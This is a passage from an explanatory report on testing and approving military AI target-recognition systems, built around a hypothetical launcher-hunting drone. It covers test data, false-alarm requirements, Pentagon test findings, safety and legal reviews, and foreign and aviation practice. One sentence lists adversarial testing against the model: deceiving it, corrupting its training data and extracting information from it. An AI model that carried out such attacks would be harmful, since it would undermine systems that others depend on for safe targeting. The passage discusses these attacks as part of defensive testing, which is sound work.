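| Training | Developer | Teaches the model; never counts as evidence of operational performance |
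| Validation | Developer | Guides the choice of settings during development; comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Developer and testers | Measures the finished model; may also come from that population |
| Independent test | Testers only | Measures the model on realistic data, including unfamiliar and faulty inputs |

The operational testers and a "trusted agent" look after the independent data set. The programme manager and the test organisations choose this agent jointly, so the programme has some influence over who handles the data.

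Secrecy matters even if the developer never trains on the independent set. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would find 90% of launchers in the long run, and learns each version's score on the same 400 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 93% by luck. A developer who picks that version will expect it to find about 93% of launchers, but the Army will get a model that finds 90%. Under the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps if testers keep adding images that no earlier version has been tested on.

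The independent set has to contain unfamiliar conditions because a model can do well on held-out data and still fail somewhere new. In the ATRNet-STAR experiment, a radar network's accuracy fell from 91% to 23% when the scenes changed. For the drone, the set might include a launcher variant the developer never saw, a forest after heavy rain, and a village full of metal roofs.

The guidebook and the manual are hard to reconcile on this point. The guidebook describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10% to 30% of their data and divide that portion between themselves and outside testers. An independent set made this way would share no images with the training data, as the manual requires, but it could still show the same launcher in the same field a second later. The manual also requires new kinds of examples, so testers can't rely on such a set alone. In practice, they need their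 own collection flights, or at least images of locations and vehicles that are entirely absent from the developer's data.

The data set should include faulty inputs because sensors and data links fail in use. Testers could include a frozen infrared frame, a radar image with the wrong time stamp, and a position error of 200 metres. They have to decide in advance what counts as a correct response. If the infrared frame is frozen, for example, the software should probably report the fault and continue with the radar alone.

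Testers need to report results separately for each type of input, because the overall detection rate depends on the mix of inputs, which the manual doesn't specify. If the model finds 95% of launchers in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones, its overall rate is 77.5% on a set with equal numbers of both, but 91.5% on a set with nine familiar images for every unfamiliar one.

### Testing the model alone

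Testers look at the training data first. The guidebook warns of "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes that aren't there because too many of its training pictures contained them. A developer who collects mostly images of launchers can cause similar false alarms, so testers should ask how many of the training images show empty ground.

If some of the images are synthetic, the guidebook suggests comparing them with real ones using principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most within a data set. For example, if real infrared images vary mainly with engine temperature but synthetic ones vary mainly with viewing angle, the simulator is probably not modeling heat correctly. A close match is weaker evidence that the synthetic images are realistic enough, since the model may rely on a detail that barely affects the overall variation.

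The standard metrics come next, and accuracy is the least useful of them. In the earlier search with 10 targets among a million locations, a model that never reports anything is 99.999% accurate. Developers often combine precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The guidebook cautions that commanders rarely value the two equally. Two models searching for 100 launchers show why:

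| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Launchers found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 60 | 7 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 90 | 60 |

Model B finds 50 percent more launchers but produces about nine times as many false reports. Which model the Army should prefer depends on how many analysts it has and what happens after a false report, and the F1 score doesn't account for either factor.

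Average scores can also hide severe failures. Testers of conventional equipment measure performance at a limited number of points and assume that it changes smoothly between them. That assumption may not hold for a neural network, because a small change in the image can greatly change its output. The guidebook therefore recommends searching for failures one step at a time, with each result determining the next test. If a farm trailer scores 0.4 as a launcher, testers turn it by five degrees, keep the angle with the higher score, change the temperature, and continue until they find a false alarm or run out of variations to try.

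A search like this shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will. Ten false alarms from 200 deliberately difficult images don't mean the system has a 5% false-alarm rate, so testers should keep these results separate from those of a representative sample.

For some networks, mathematical proof can supplement testing. Software can sometimes prove that no change in pixel brightness below a certain size will alter the label the network gives a particular image. The proof covers only that image and that type of change, and the original label may be wrong.

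### How much a test covers

According to the manual, testers should define what makes a test adequate. Its two example measures are how much the test data differ from the training data and whether the data include combinations of features that occur in the field.

For the drone, testers might list four types of terrain, three seasons, day and night, four radar viewing angles, and three cover conditions (none, trees and camouflage nets). That makes 288 combinations, too many for separate flights. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of conditions appear together in at least one flight. There are 101 pairs, and 16 well-chosen flights can include them all. A data set with launchers under nets and launchers in winter, but none under nets in winter, would be missing one pair.

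This is a good way to find gaps, but it has limits. Covering every group of three conditions would take at least 48 flights. A single image counts as covering a pair of conditions, although it gives almost no information about the error rate under them. The method also misses any condition that isn't on the list, such as smoke.

Testers also need to be careful when measuring how much the test data differs from the training data. They could increase the difference by adding pictures of ships, which would make the test more varied but no more relevant to launchers.

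Documents from the developer help testers decide what to test. A data card records where the data came from and how people labelled and processed them. A model card lists the model's intended uses, measured performance and known weaknesses. If the drone's data card shows that only 2% of infrared images come from days above 30°C, testers should plan flights in hot weather. The manual requires both cards in the test strategy, but the developer writes them, so they are better as a guide to testing than as evidence of performance.

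Testers may also want the training data and the model itself, which many companies regard as trade secrets. The guidebook advises programmes to negotiate access in the contract, and suggests asking for bids with different levels of access. Without access, testers can sometimes examine only the complete system. They could still count the drone's false alarms, but they would struggle to tell whether the radar model, the infrared model or the fusion software caused them.

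### Testing the model inside the system

Engineers may have to shrink a model to run it on the drone's small processor, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of such conversions. Even a small change in scores can have a large effect. In the earlier bell-curve example, where a threshold of 3.72 allowed one false alarm per 10,000 locations, a conversion that raised every score by 0.3 would triple the false alarms.

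The AI office recommends adding components one at a time and testing after each step. The team might first run the radar model on the drone's processor with recorded data, then connect the live radar, then the infrared camera, and finally the fusion software. If false alarms jump at the third step, the cause is probably the camera or its connection. If the team had assembled everything at once, it would have many more possible causes to check.

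The manual also requires testers to evaluate each model and the models' combined results. The conflict tests described earlier, such as delaying one sensor or pairing data from different scenes, belong at this stage.

Live fire testing examines how well equipment survives attack and how well weapons destroy their targets. For AI, testers also have to include attempts to deceive the model, corrupt its training data, and extract information from it. For the drone, an opposing team could try to make a farm truck look like a launcher to both sensors.

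### Simulating rare conditions

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous for live tests, such as a launcher beside a burning fuel depot while an enemy jams the radar. The manual allows simulation to supplement live data if testers check the simulation and the responsible authority accepts it for that use. The most realistic simulations run the system's real software on simulated sensor data.

Testers check the simulation against live flights. Suppose the simulation predicts 0.03 false alarms per square kilometre over farmland, or 6 in 200 square kilometres, but real flights over that area produce 15. If the simulation were accurate, a result that high would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests, so testers shouldn't use the simulation to estimate false alarms over farmland until someone has fixed it.

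But agreement over farmland wouldn't show that the simulation is right about the fuel depot. The guidebook acknowledges that existing methods can't validate a simulation in regions without live data if the system's behaviour changes abruptly there. This is a serious limitation because testers often need the simulation for those conditions. The guidebook also lists errors in sensor timing and missing features of the real environment as likely problems. If a simulation reveals a failure, testers can try to reproduce it with real equipment. Simulation is therefore more convincing when it reveals a failure than when it suggests that a rare failure never happens.

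### Trials with users

In operational tests, typical soldiers use the drone for realistic missions. The manual requires evaluating the users and the system together, including how easy the system is to use and whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The AI office breaks this down into 13 concepts, including how well users know the system's limits and how well their trust matches its performance. It found no ready-made measures for two of the concepts: explanations of the AI's output, and unexpected behaviour that emerges in use.

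A trial for the drone could have each crew search some areas with the detection software and others without it. Observers would record how many real launchers and how many false ones the crew reported, and how long each search took. The order should vary between crews, because people improve with practice. Some areas should contain no launchers, so that crews don't learn to expect one in every area.

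The number of crews matters as much as the number of images. Testers learn more about future users from ten crews running one mission each than from one crew running ten. The AI office also warns against using engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews to judge the quality of training, since they may cope with problems that an ordinary unit could not.

### Writing a false-alarm requirement for the drone

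None of these rules sets a general limit on false alarms. The manual requires a test strategy to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", along with others suited to the mission, but each programme's requirements set the values to be met. This is reasonable, since a missile seeker and a system that advises analysts can tolerate very different rates. However, a programme with a vague requirement can pass its tests without anyone establishing that its false-alarm rate is acceptable.

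The guidebook gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that is hard to test. It could mean the average person or the best one, and it could mean performing as well as they typically do or avoiding bad mistakes as well as they do. People's performance also varies from day to day. A numerical requirement derived from the mission is easier to test.

Suppose the drone searches 100 square kilometres an hour, an analyst needs two minutes to reject a false report, and the unit can spare ten minutes an hour for this. The analyst can then handle five false alarms an hour, or 0.05 per square kilometre. A tester could write the requirement as follows:

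| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| False alarms | No more than 0.05 per square kilometre searched |
| Detection | At least 80% of launchers found |
| Misidentification | No more than 2% of civilian trucks in view labelled as launchers |
| Conditions | Day and night, both sensors working, one threshold fixed before the test; the false-alarm limit applies separately in desert, farmland, forest and villages |
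| Counting | Each object counts once per pass, however many frames it appears in; a report within 10 metres of a launcher counts as a detection |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit |

The separate limits for each terrain prevent low false-alarm rates in some terrains from offsetting a high rate in another. A system with 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre in three terrains and 0.15 in villages would average 0.045 and meet an overall limit of 0.05, but a unit working in villages would get three times as many false alarms as the limit allows.

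The requirement contains no precision figure, because precision would change with the number of launchers in the area.

Testers next decide how much ground to search. If false alarms occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which testers can use to calculate the area needed for 95% confidence. The last two columns show the chance that a system passes if its true false-alarm rate is half the limit.

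| False alarms allowed per terrain | Area per terrain | Chance of passing one terrain | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 km² | 22% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 340 km² | 77% | 34% |
| 20 | 582 km² | 94% | 76% |

All three plans give the Army the same protection against accepting a bad system, but the smallest would reject almost every good one. The largest takes about 23 hours of searching across all four terrains. Even that may not be enough, because false alarms tend to cluster, for example around one industrial estate. If the variance of false-alarm counts between sites is three times their average, testers need to search roughly three times the area.

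To test detection, the Army could place launchers or realistic copies in 100 separate positions and allow 13 misses. A system with a true detection rate of 90% would pass 88% of the time. To test misidentification, it could use 315 civilian trucks and allow two errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass 79% of the time. Even a system comfortably better than every limit would pass both of these tests and the largest false-alarm test only about 53% of the time. The programme would have to pay for more testing, accept less confidence, or look for a system that beats the limits by an even wider margin. It should choose before the test, because relaxing the limits after a failure would make the requirement meaningless.

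### Retesting after fielding

The manual extends testing into the period after fielding, but it leaves the triggers to each programme. The programme manager has to write down the criteria for new tests, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. New sensors, new data feeds and new threats are among the reasons for another evaluation. For the drone, the plan might include these:

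| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The Army fits a new infrared camera | Repeat the integration tests and the false-alarm flights |
| The developer retrains a model | Run the whole independent set and compare each result with the old version's |
| A unit takes the drone to snowy terrain for the first time | Fly over empty ground, then over launchers at known positions |
| False alarms stay well above the usual rate for several days | Return to an earlier version or a safer mode while testers investigate |

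Even minor retraining calls for a full test, because training is partly random and can produce different models from the same data. A new version might correct 30 old errors and introduce 25 new ones. Its overall score would improve slightly, but if the new errors were school buses labelled as launchers, the Army would be better off with the old version.

The monitoring also depends on early design choices. Detecting drift may require the drone to record inputs that no single mission needs, and the guidebook advises testers to raise this with designers. If the drone keeps only its final detections, analysts may notice more false alarms after a move but have no images to help them find the cause.

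### The operational test office's fiscal 2025 report

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational tests independently of the programmes. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers two of the most relevant programmes: the Sentinel A4, an Army radar that detects, classifies and tracks aircraft, drones and missiles, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a Navy network that fuses tracking data from ships and aircraft. Neither entry gives a rate of false tracks or misidentifications, because neither programme had finished the necessary tests.

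The Army ran the first phase of the Sentinel A4's operational test at White Sands, New Mexico, from February to April 2025. The radars did not represent the production version, the network was not set up as it would be in combat, and the weapons that would use the radar's tracks were missing. In March, DOT&E told the Army that the plan was inadequate. For a second phase in early 2026, the Army planned to use one early production radar and two prototypes. It chose not to compare the new radar directly with its predecessor, although one was at the test site. Running both against the same birds, weather and terrain would have been a simple way to learn whether the new radar produces more false tracks.

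Testing of the Navy's fusion network ran into different problems. The USS Chosin and the USS Mustin carried out tracking exercises together, but mechanical and electrical faults on the Chosin shortened the test. Maintenance and competing duties prevented planned tests on the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. DOT&E concluded that it had too little data to judge whether the network was effective on three classes of ship. The Navy now expects to finish testing in fiscal 2028.

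A third entry shows how few results a field trial can produce. The Small Diameter Bomb II uses a multimode seeker to locate and identify targets. From November 2023, the Navy tried to complete two remaining tests against moving targets at sea with F/A-18 aircraft. Eight attempts failed or were cancelled, for reasons that included bad weather, a faulty bomb rack, wrong encryption keys and a weapon malfunction. The Navy completed both tests in April 2025, and one succeeded. Two releases can help check that the equipment works together, but they are too few to establish an error rate of a few per cent.

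Across all programmes, DOT&E found the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It judged four of 11 systems (36%) operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years, but with so few systems that drop could easily be chance. The gaps in testing in ten evaluations matter more for false detections. Their causes included unrepresentative equipment, poor simulations and too little data for rigorous analysis.

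### Disagreements over method and the planned overhaul

The Pentagon's AI office, one of the sharpest critics of current test methods, calls them insufficient for AI because they assume that testers can predict performance from a small number of test points. The guidebook adds that standard experimental designs tend to make AI look more predictable than it is. DOT&E still promotes such designs as a way to get the most information from limited resources.

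The two positions can be reconciled. A planned experiment is a good way to estimate the drone's average false-alarm rate over farmland, while a search for failures is a better way to discover that the drone always mistakes a certain grain silo for a launcher. A programme that has the money for only one will learn either how often the system is wrong or some of the ways it can be badly wrong.

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has criticised weapons testing more generally. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), an article about a December 2025 GAO report, describes the Air Force's difficulty in getting timely access to data on its T-7A training aircraft. The Pentagon partly agreed with five of the GAO's recommendations and rejected one. The Navy turned down a proposal that test plans include agreements on how to collect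 continuing user feedback. Losing such feedback would matter for an AI detector, because users who reject its false reports are often the first to know that the rate of false reports has risen.

To speed up testing, DOT&E wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from a system's whole life. This could give the drone's testers many more hours of flight data. But those data would include conditions and targets the developer had already seen, so they couldn't replace a hidden, independent data set. DOT&E also has fewer people to check such plans after losing nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

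The rules are changing unevenly. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E promised to overhaul test policy and manuals, but in July the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed Manual 5000.101 in its original version of 9 December 2024. The requirements process, however, has already changed. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that on 15 January 2026 the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the system on which the 2025 guidebook is based. The guidebook's advice on how to test a false-alarm limit is therefore still sound, but its instructions for getting one into a programme's requirements are outdated.

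## Accreditation, safety certification and legal review

After a drone passes its tests, several offices must each approve a different aspect of it before it is cleared for use. For example, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, lists safety certification separately from other certifications of AI-enabled systems.

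Suppose the Army arms the launcher-hunting drone with a small missile. Four kinds of approval could then matter for its false detections.

| Approval | What it examines | Who decides | General limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accreditation | How the supplier developed and tested the model | NGA | None published |
| Safety review | What accidents the whole system could cause, and how likely they are | The programme manager or a more senior official, depending on the risk | None |
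| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Design, testing and human control | Three senior Pentagon officials, twice | None |
| Legal review | Whether the law permits the weapon in its intended use | Military department lawyers | None |

The drone also needs an airworthiness approval, which covers flight safety but not its ability to tell a truck from a launcher.

### NGA's accreditation of computer-vision models

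In September 2024, NGA announced a pilot programme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the method and robustness of a programme's "model development and test procedures". The announcement gives no maximum error rate for the models themselves.

The agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, connected the pilot to misidentification. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, he said positive identification determines whether the United States is correct or owes an apology. He hoped the pilot would lead to common standards for geospatial models across the Pentagon. The pilot was to cover generative AI as well as traditional computer vision.

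In 2026 NGA opened the accreditation process to companies in a campaign running until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process and says accreditation could help a company win government contracts, because buyers would consider its model vetted for operational use. Both reports date from May, and NGA doesn't appear to have published any results since, so it is unclear how many models companies submitted, how many failed, or what uses the accreditations cover.

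A review of procedures can't by itself establish that a model is "vetted for operational use." Suppose supplier A keeps its test images strictly separate from its training data and honestly reports a precision of 60%. Supplier B reports 90%, but half its test images show vehicles from the training set. Reviewers would rightly prefer A's evidence, but four in ten of A's detections were false, too many for a unit that can tolerate only one in ten. The unit would also still need results for A's model on its own terrain.

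In *National Security Space Programs*, his testimony to Congress, NGA deputy director Markham (2026) put the output of the agency's Maven programme at millions of detections. Even at a precision of 95%, two million detections would include 100,000 false ones. The testimony gives no figure for precision and doesn't mention accreditation.

NGA also certifies people who develop or use geospatial models, through a responsible-AI course that ends with participants signing a pledge. NGA intends the course to cover the law of armed conflict and ways to limit collateral damage. Certified users may be better at questioning doubtful detections, but their certification doesn't affect how often the model produces them.

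### Safety review under MIL-STD-882

Engineers begin a system safety review by listing the ways a system could cause accidental death, injury or damage. They then reduce each risk as far as they can and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. The method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), covers software as well as hardware, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that programmes must also assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

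Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level. An accident that could kill someone belongs in the highest severity category, "catastrophic". The standard's example scale for probability then leads to the following risk levels for such an accident:

| Chance over the system's life | Risk level | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The acquisition chief of the service |
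| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

Suppose the armed drone reports 2,000 launchers over its life, and one report in 100,000 leads to a strike on a civilian truck. The chance of at least one such strike is about 2%, so the risk is rated "high". It would drop to "serious" only if fewer than one report in two million led to such a strike. No affordable test of the recognition model could show this, so the programme would have to rely largely on the people and safeguards between a report and a strike.

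This review therefore counts accidents rather than false detections. A drone that makes 100 false reports a day could receive a lower risk rating than one that makes a single false report a day if analysts caught nearly all of the first drone's mistakes. This is a sensible way to compare whole systems, but the result depends on an estimate of how many errors people will catch.

Software gets an additional rating, because engineers can rarely calculate how likely it is to fail. The rating combines the severity of the possible accident with how much control the software has. If the drone only suggests targets, a programme might classify its software as "influential". For a potentially fatal hazard, engineers would analyse the software's requirements and architecture and run thorough safety tests. If the software can fire the missile by itself, they must also analyse the detailed design and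 the code.

The extra code analysis reveals less about a neural network's reliability than it seems to. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it looks the same whether the network recognises launchers well or badly. How well it recognises them depends on millions of learned values that no engineer can check line by line. Code analysis can find a programming error that swaps two class labels, but finding out that the network mistakes grain trailers for launchers requires testing it on images of grain trailers.

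If a contract names no specific tasks, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard makes only its definitions and general requirements mandatory. A programme manager who wants a separate hazard analysis of the recognition model should therefore write it into the contract. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for giving little guidance on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

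Local rules can change the ratings too. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its test centres, treats "serious" risks as "high". A risk rating is therefore hard to interpret without the matrix used to assign it. The standard may also change, since a Pentagon working group had the task of reviewing and updating it in 2024, according to a presentation published by NDIA, a defence-industry association.

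### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The strictest American approval applies only to certain autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

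The armed drone could be either semi-autonomous or autonomous. If an analyst picks one launcher on the screen and the missile flies to it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found the launcher, identified it and recommended the attack. If the analyst tells the drone to attack any launcher in a valley, the weapon is autonomous. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank or a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific group.

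Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. Some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they engage only equipment and an operator can intervene. This exemption makes sense when there are only seconds to respond, but it means a ship's gun and a drone with similar recognition software can go through very different approvals. The directive doesn't cover the unarmed version of the drone.

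Weapons that do need senior review need it twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Operators can exercise appropriate human judgment and follow the law of war |
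| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed reliability and effectiveness in such conditions |
| Correction and monitoring | The design limits the probability and consequences of failures | Developers can reprogram the system quickly, and someone monitors changes in its environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

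The planned use matters because an error rate per object is a poor measure of the risk of a whole mission. Suppose the drone misidentifies 2% of civilian trucks as launchers and attacks the first object it labels that way. If errors are independent, it has about a 10% chance of attacking a truck first when it passes five trucks before reaching a real launcher, and a 64% chance when it passes 50. A commander could therefore reduce the risk more by restricting the search to an empty stretch of desert than the developer could by halving the error rate.

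The directive includes enemy decoys and human error in its definition of failure, so a supplier can't dismiss an attack on a civilian truck as enemy deception or a crew mistake. But programmes need to reduce unintended attacks only to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The directive says this doesn't mean minimising risk by never attacking anything. It gives no figure for an acceptable level but requires test standards that match the potential consequences of an unintended attack.

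A reviewer could demand a separate figure for each weapon and location, though a single figure for all weapons would make little sense. The directive moves toward this by making the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Without such thresholds, two weapons with the same expected harm to civilians could get different decisions because different officials reviewed them.

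Approval covers a particular version and use. The weapon needs both reviews again if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Adding a new class of targets would probably require new reviews. Retraining the model on more images of the same launcher is harder to judge, because it can change many individual decisions without changing the weapon's stated purpose.

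The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The directive dates from January 2023, and the Pentagon is under orders to update it.

### Legal review and the presumption of civilian status

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the result, and they rarely do.

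The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it reviews new weapons under its own policies. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Department of Defense policy makes the military departments responsible for legal reviews of planned purchases and modifications. The reviews must consider domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on weapons that also need senior approval.

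Three rules of the protocol are especially relevant to false detections:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct attacks only against military objectives. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is indiscriminate.
- **Precautions.** Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't.
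- **Doubt.** Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools.

States disagree about how much doubt is enough to require a presumption of civilian status. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that a person must be presumed civilian only if substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual formerly rejected a general legal presumption of civilian status, but under its July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. None of these texts defines the required level of doubt as a percentage.

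The false-alarm requirement for the drone in the previous section shows how much doubt a compliant system can leave. It allows 0.05 false alarms per square kilometre, allows the drone to misidentify 2% of civilian trucks, and requires it to find 80% of launchers. In a search of 100 square kilometres with 500 civilian trucks and two launchers, a system that only just met these limits would produce, on average:

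| What is really there | Reports of a launcher |
|---|---|
| Nothing of military interest | 5 |
| A civilian truck | 10 |
| A launcher | 1.6 |

Only about one report in ten would be correct, so an attacker who had only the label would have strong reason to doubt it. The drone might still be useful, since it narrows a search of 100 square kilometres to about 17 places to check more closely. A weapon that attacked all 17 would raise a very different legal question, even with the same model and test results.

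### Whether an error rate can show compliance

Lawyers disagree about how much such a calculation can settle. One side argues that legal reviewers have to predict how the weapon will behave before anyone uses it in war. A reviewer who doesn't know how often the drone mistakes a truck for a launcher has little basis for deciding whether operators can direct it at launchers. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position in its 2006 guide to weapon reviews, which lists accuracy and reliability among the technical evidence reviewers should consider.

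The other side objects that the rules on distinction and doubt apply to the particular object under attack, while an error rate averages over many. If the drone misidentifies 2% of trucks overall but 40% of a certain model of water tanker, the average understates the risk to a tanker's driver. A commander who knows about the tankers can't rely on the average when one appears on the screen.

The duty to take feasible precautions adds another difficulty, because what is feasible changes with the situation. If a second drone could inspect the target in two minutes without risk, attacking with a 5% chance of error could be unlawful. If a launcher is about to fire at a town and nobody can check further, the same 5% might be acceptable. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, two specialists in the law of war, argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty an attacker needs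 depends on the circumstances.

People often argue that a system should be lawful if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, but that can't settle whether a given attack was lawful, because the law requires commanders to take feasible precautions however good their system is. The comparison with soldiers is still useful if the conditions match. Soldiers who correctly recognise 84% of tanks in images may do much better when they can wait, move closer or ask another unit. Their mistakes may also be less systematic than those of a model that repeats the same error on every drone in the fleet.

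A high enough error rate in the intended conditions can show that a weapon is unfit for its intended use. But a low rate can't show that every later attack will be lawful, because it doesn't measure who is near the target or what else the commander knows. A legal reviewer can connect the measured rate to later attacks by approving the weapon only for conditions in which that rate applies, such as open desert with no civilian traffic and both sensors working.

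Reviewers also need the errors broken down by type of object. A total error rate of 1% could mean that the model confuses two kinds of enemy launcher, which may have little legal importance, or that it labels school buses as launchers. Test reports often combine these errors in a single misidentification score because developers count both as wrong class labels.

Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs a weapon review. Some regard it as part of a "means or method of warfare" because its output shapes the attack. Others treat it as intelligence support and leave the legal check to the people who plan each strike. Under the second view, a model can influence thousands of attacks without a weapons lawyer seeing its error rates.

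### British, NATO, European and Chinese approaches

Britain combines a general AI directive with separate safety and legal reviews. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons. It requires that senior officers have specific responsibility for AI and that project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Because it applies to such different systems, it leaves each project to set its own performance limits.

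The larger difference from American practice is in safety. British defence projects have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They also have to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. For example, if a cheap second sensor would halve the number of civilian trucks the drone misidentifies, the project would need a good reason to leave it out, even if an official was willing to accept the existing risk. The safety case is also useful for learned models because the developer has to explain why results from test images should apply to the place of use.

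Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so it carries out Article 36 reviews to determine whether a weapon is lawful. A good safety case can't establish this, because a weapon could reliably work as its designers intended and still be unlawful.

In 2021 NATO members agreed on six principles for the use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In February 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board started work on a certification standard to turn these into practical checks. In its revised strategy of July 2024, the alliance called for an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI. Common methods would let one member reuse another's evidence, but each country would remain responsible for its own weapons and legal reviews. A member that is party to Additional Protocol I could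 not meet its Article 36 obligations by citing an American approval.

The European Defence Agency supports cooperation between EU governments but doesn't approve their weapons. Its 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence collects recommendations on standards, verification, human factors, ethics and law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells the same recognition model to border police and an army may therefore face different legal requirements for each.

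China uses national military standards with the prefix GJB, many of which are not public. GJB 900A, from 2012, sets general requirements for equipment safety and, like MIL-STD-882, calls for hazard analysis throughout development. China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983, so Article 36 requires it to review the legality of new weapons, but it doesn't publish the reviews. Much Chinese research on radar recognition is public, but its benchmark scores don't show what error rate the Chinese military accepts before fielding a system.

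### Aviation as a stricter comparison

Civil aviation sets numerical limits on how often a failure may occur, based on the harm it could cause. For large passenger aircraft, a failure condition that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. The usual limit for the next most serious category is once in ten million flight hours. A regulator independent of the manufacturer and the airline decides whether the evidence is good enough.

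Engineers cannot show by flight testing that a system meets the strictest limit, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of one aircraft flying continuously. They instead divide the system into parts, calculate how the parts' failures combine, and look for causes that could disable several parts at once.

A backup channel can lose much of its benefit if the same cause can make both channels fail, just as a second sensor does when metal roofs trigger false detections in both radar and infrared. Aviation engineers therefore have to check for common causes of failure before they claim a safety benefit from a second channel. Developers of sensor-fusion systems rarely provide comparable evidence when they call their sensors independent.

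DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aviation software, requires engineers working on the most critical software to trace each requirement to the code and its tests, and to show that the tests have exercised the decisions in the code. These checks work well for a program with an explicit rule such as "if altitude is below 500 feet, sound the alarm". A neural network performs almost the same calculations on every image, so a few pictures can exercise nearly all its code without showing whether it recognises aircraft in fog.

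The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. For what the agency calls learning assurance, developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model will perform on new data. They also have to plan for monitoring the system in use.

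For the drone, this approach would mean listing the permitted terrain, weather, sensor angles and types of launcher, then showing that the data cover them. The drone would also need to detect when it has left those conditions, for example by comparing the radar's viewing angle with the angles in its training library. A high average score on a test set would be only one part of the case.

Meeting the aviation standard would be harder for a weapon than for an airliner, even with the same care and money. An airliner's sensors mostly face conditions, such as fog, that nobody designed to fool them. An enemy can learn which images confuse a weapon's camera and disguise equipment to match, for example by hiding a launcher under a new kind of net.

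## How operators handle false detections, and what past incidents show

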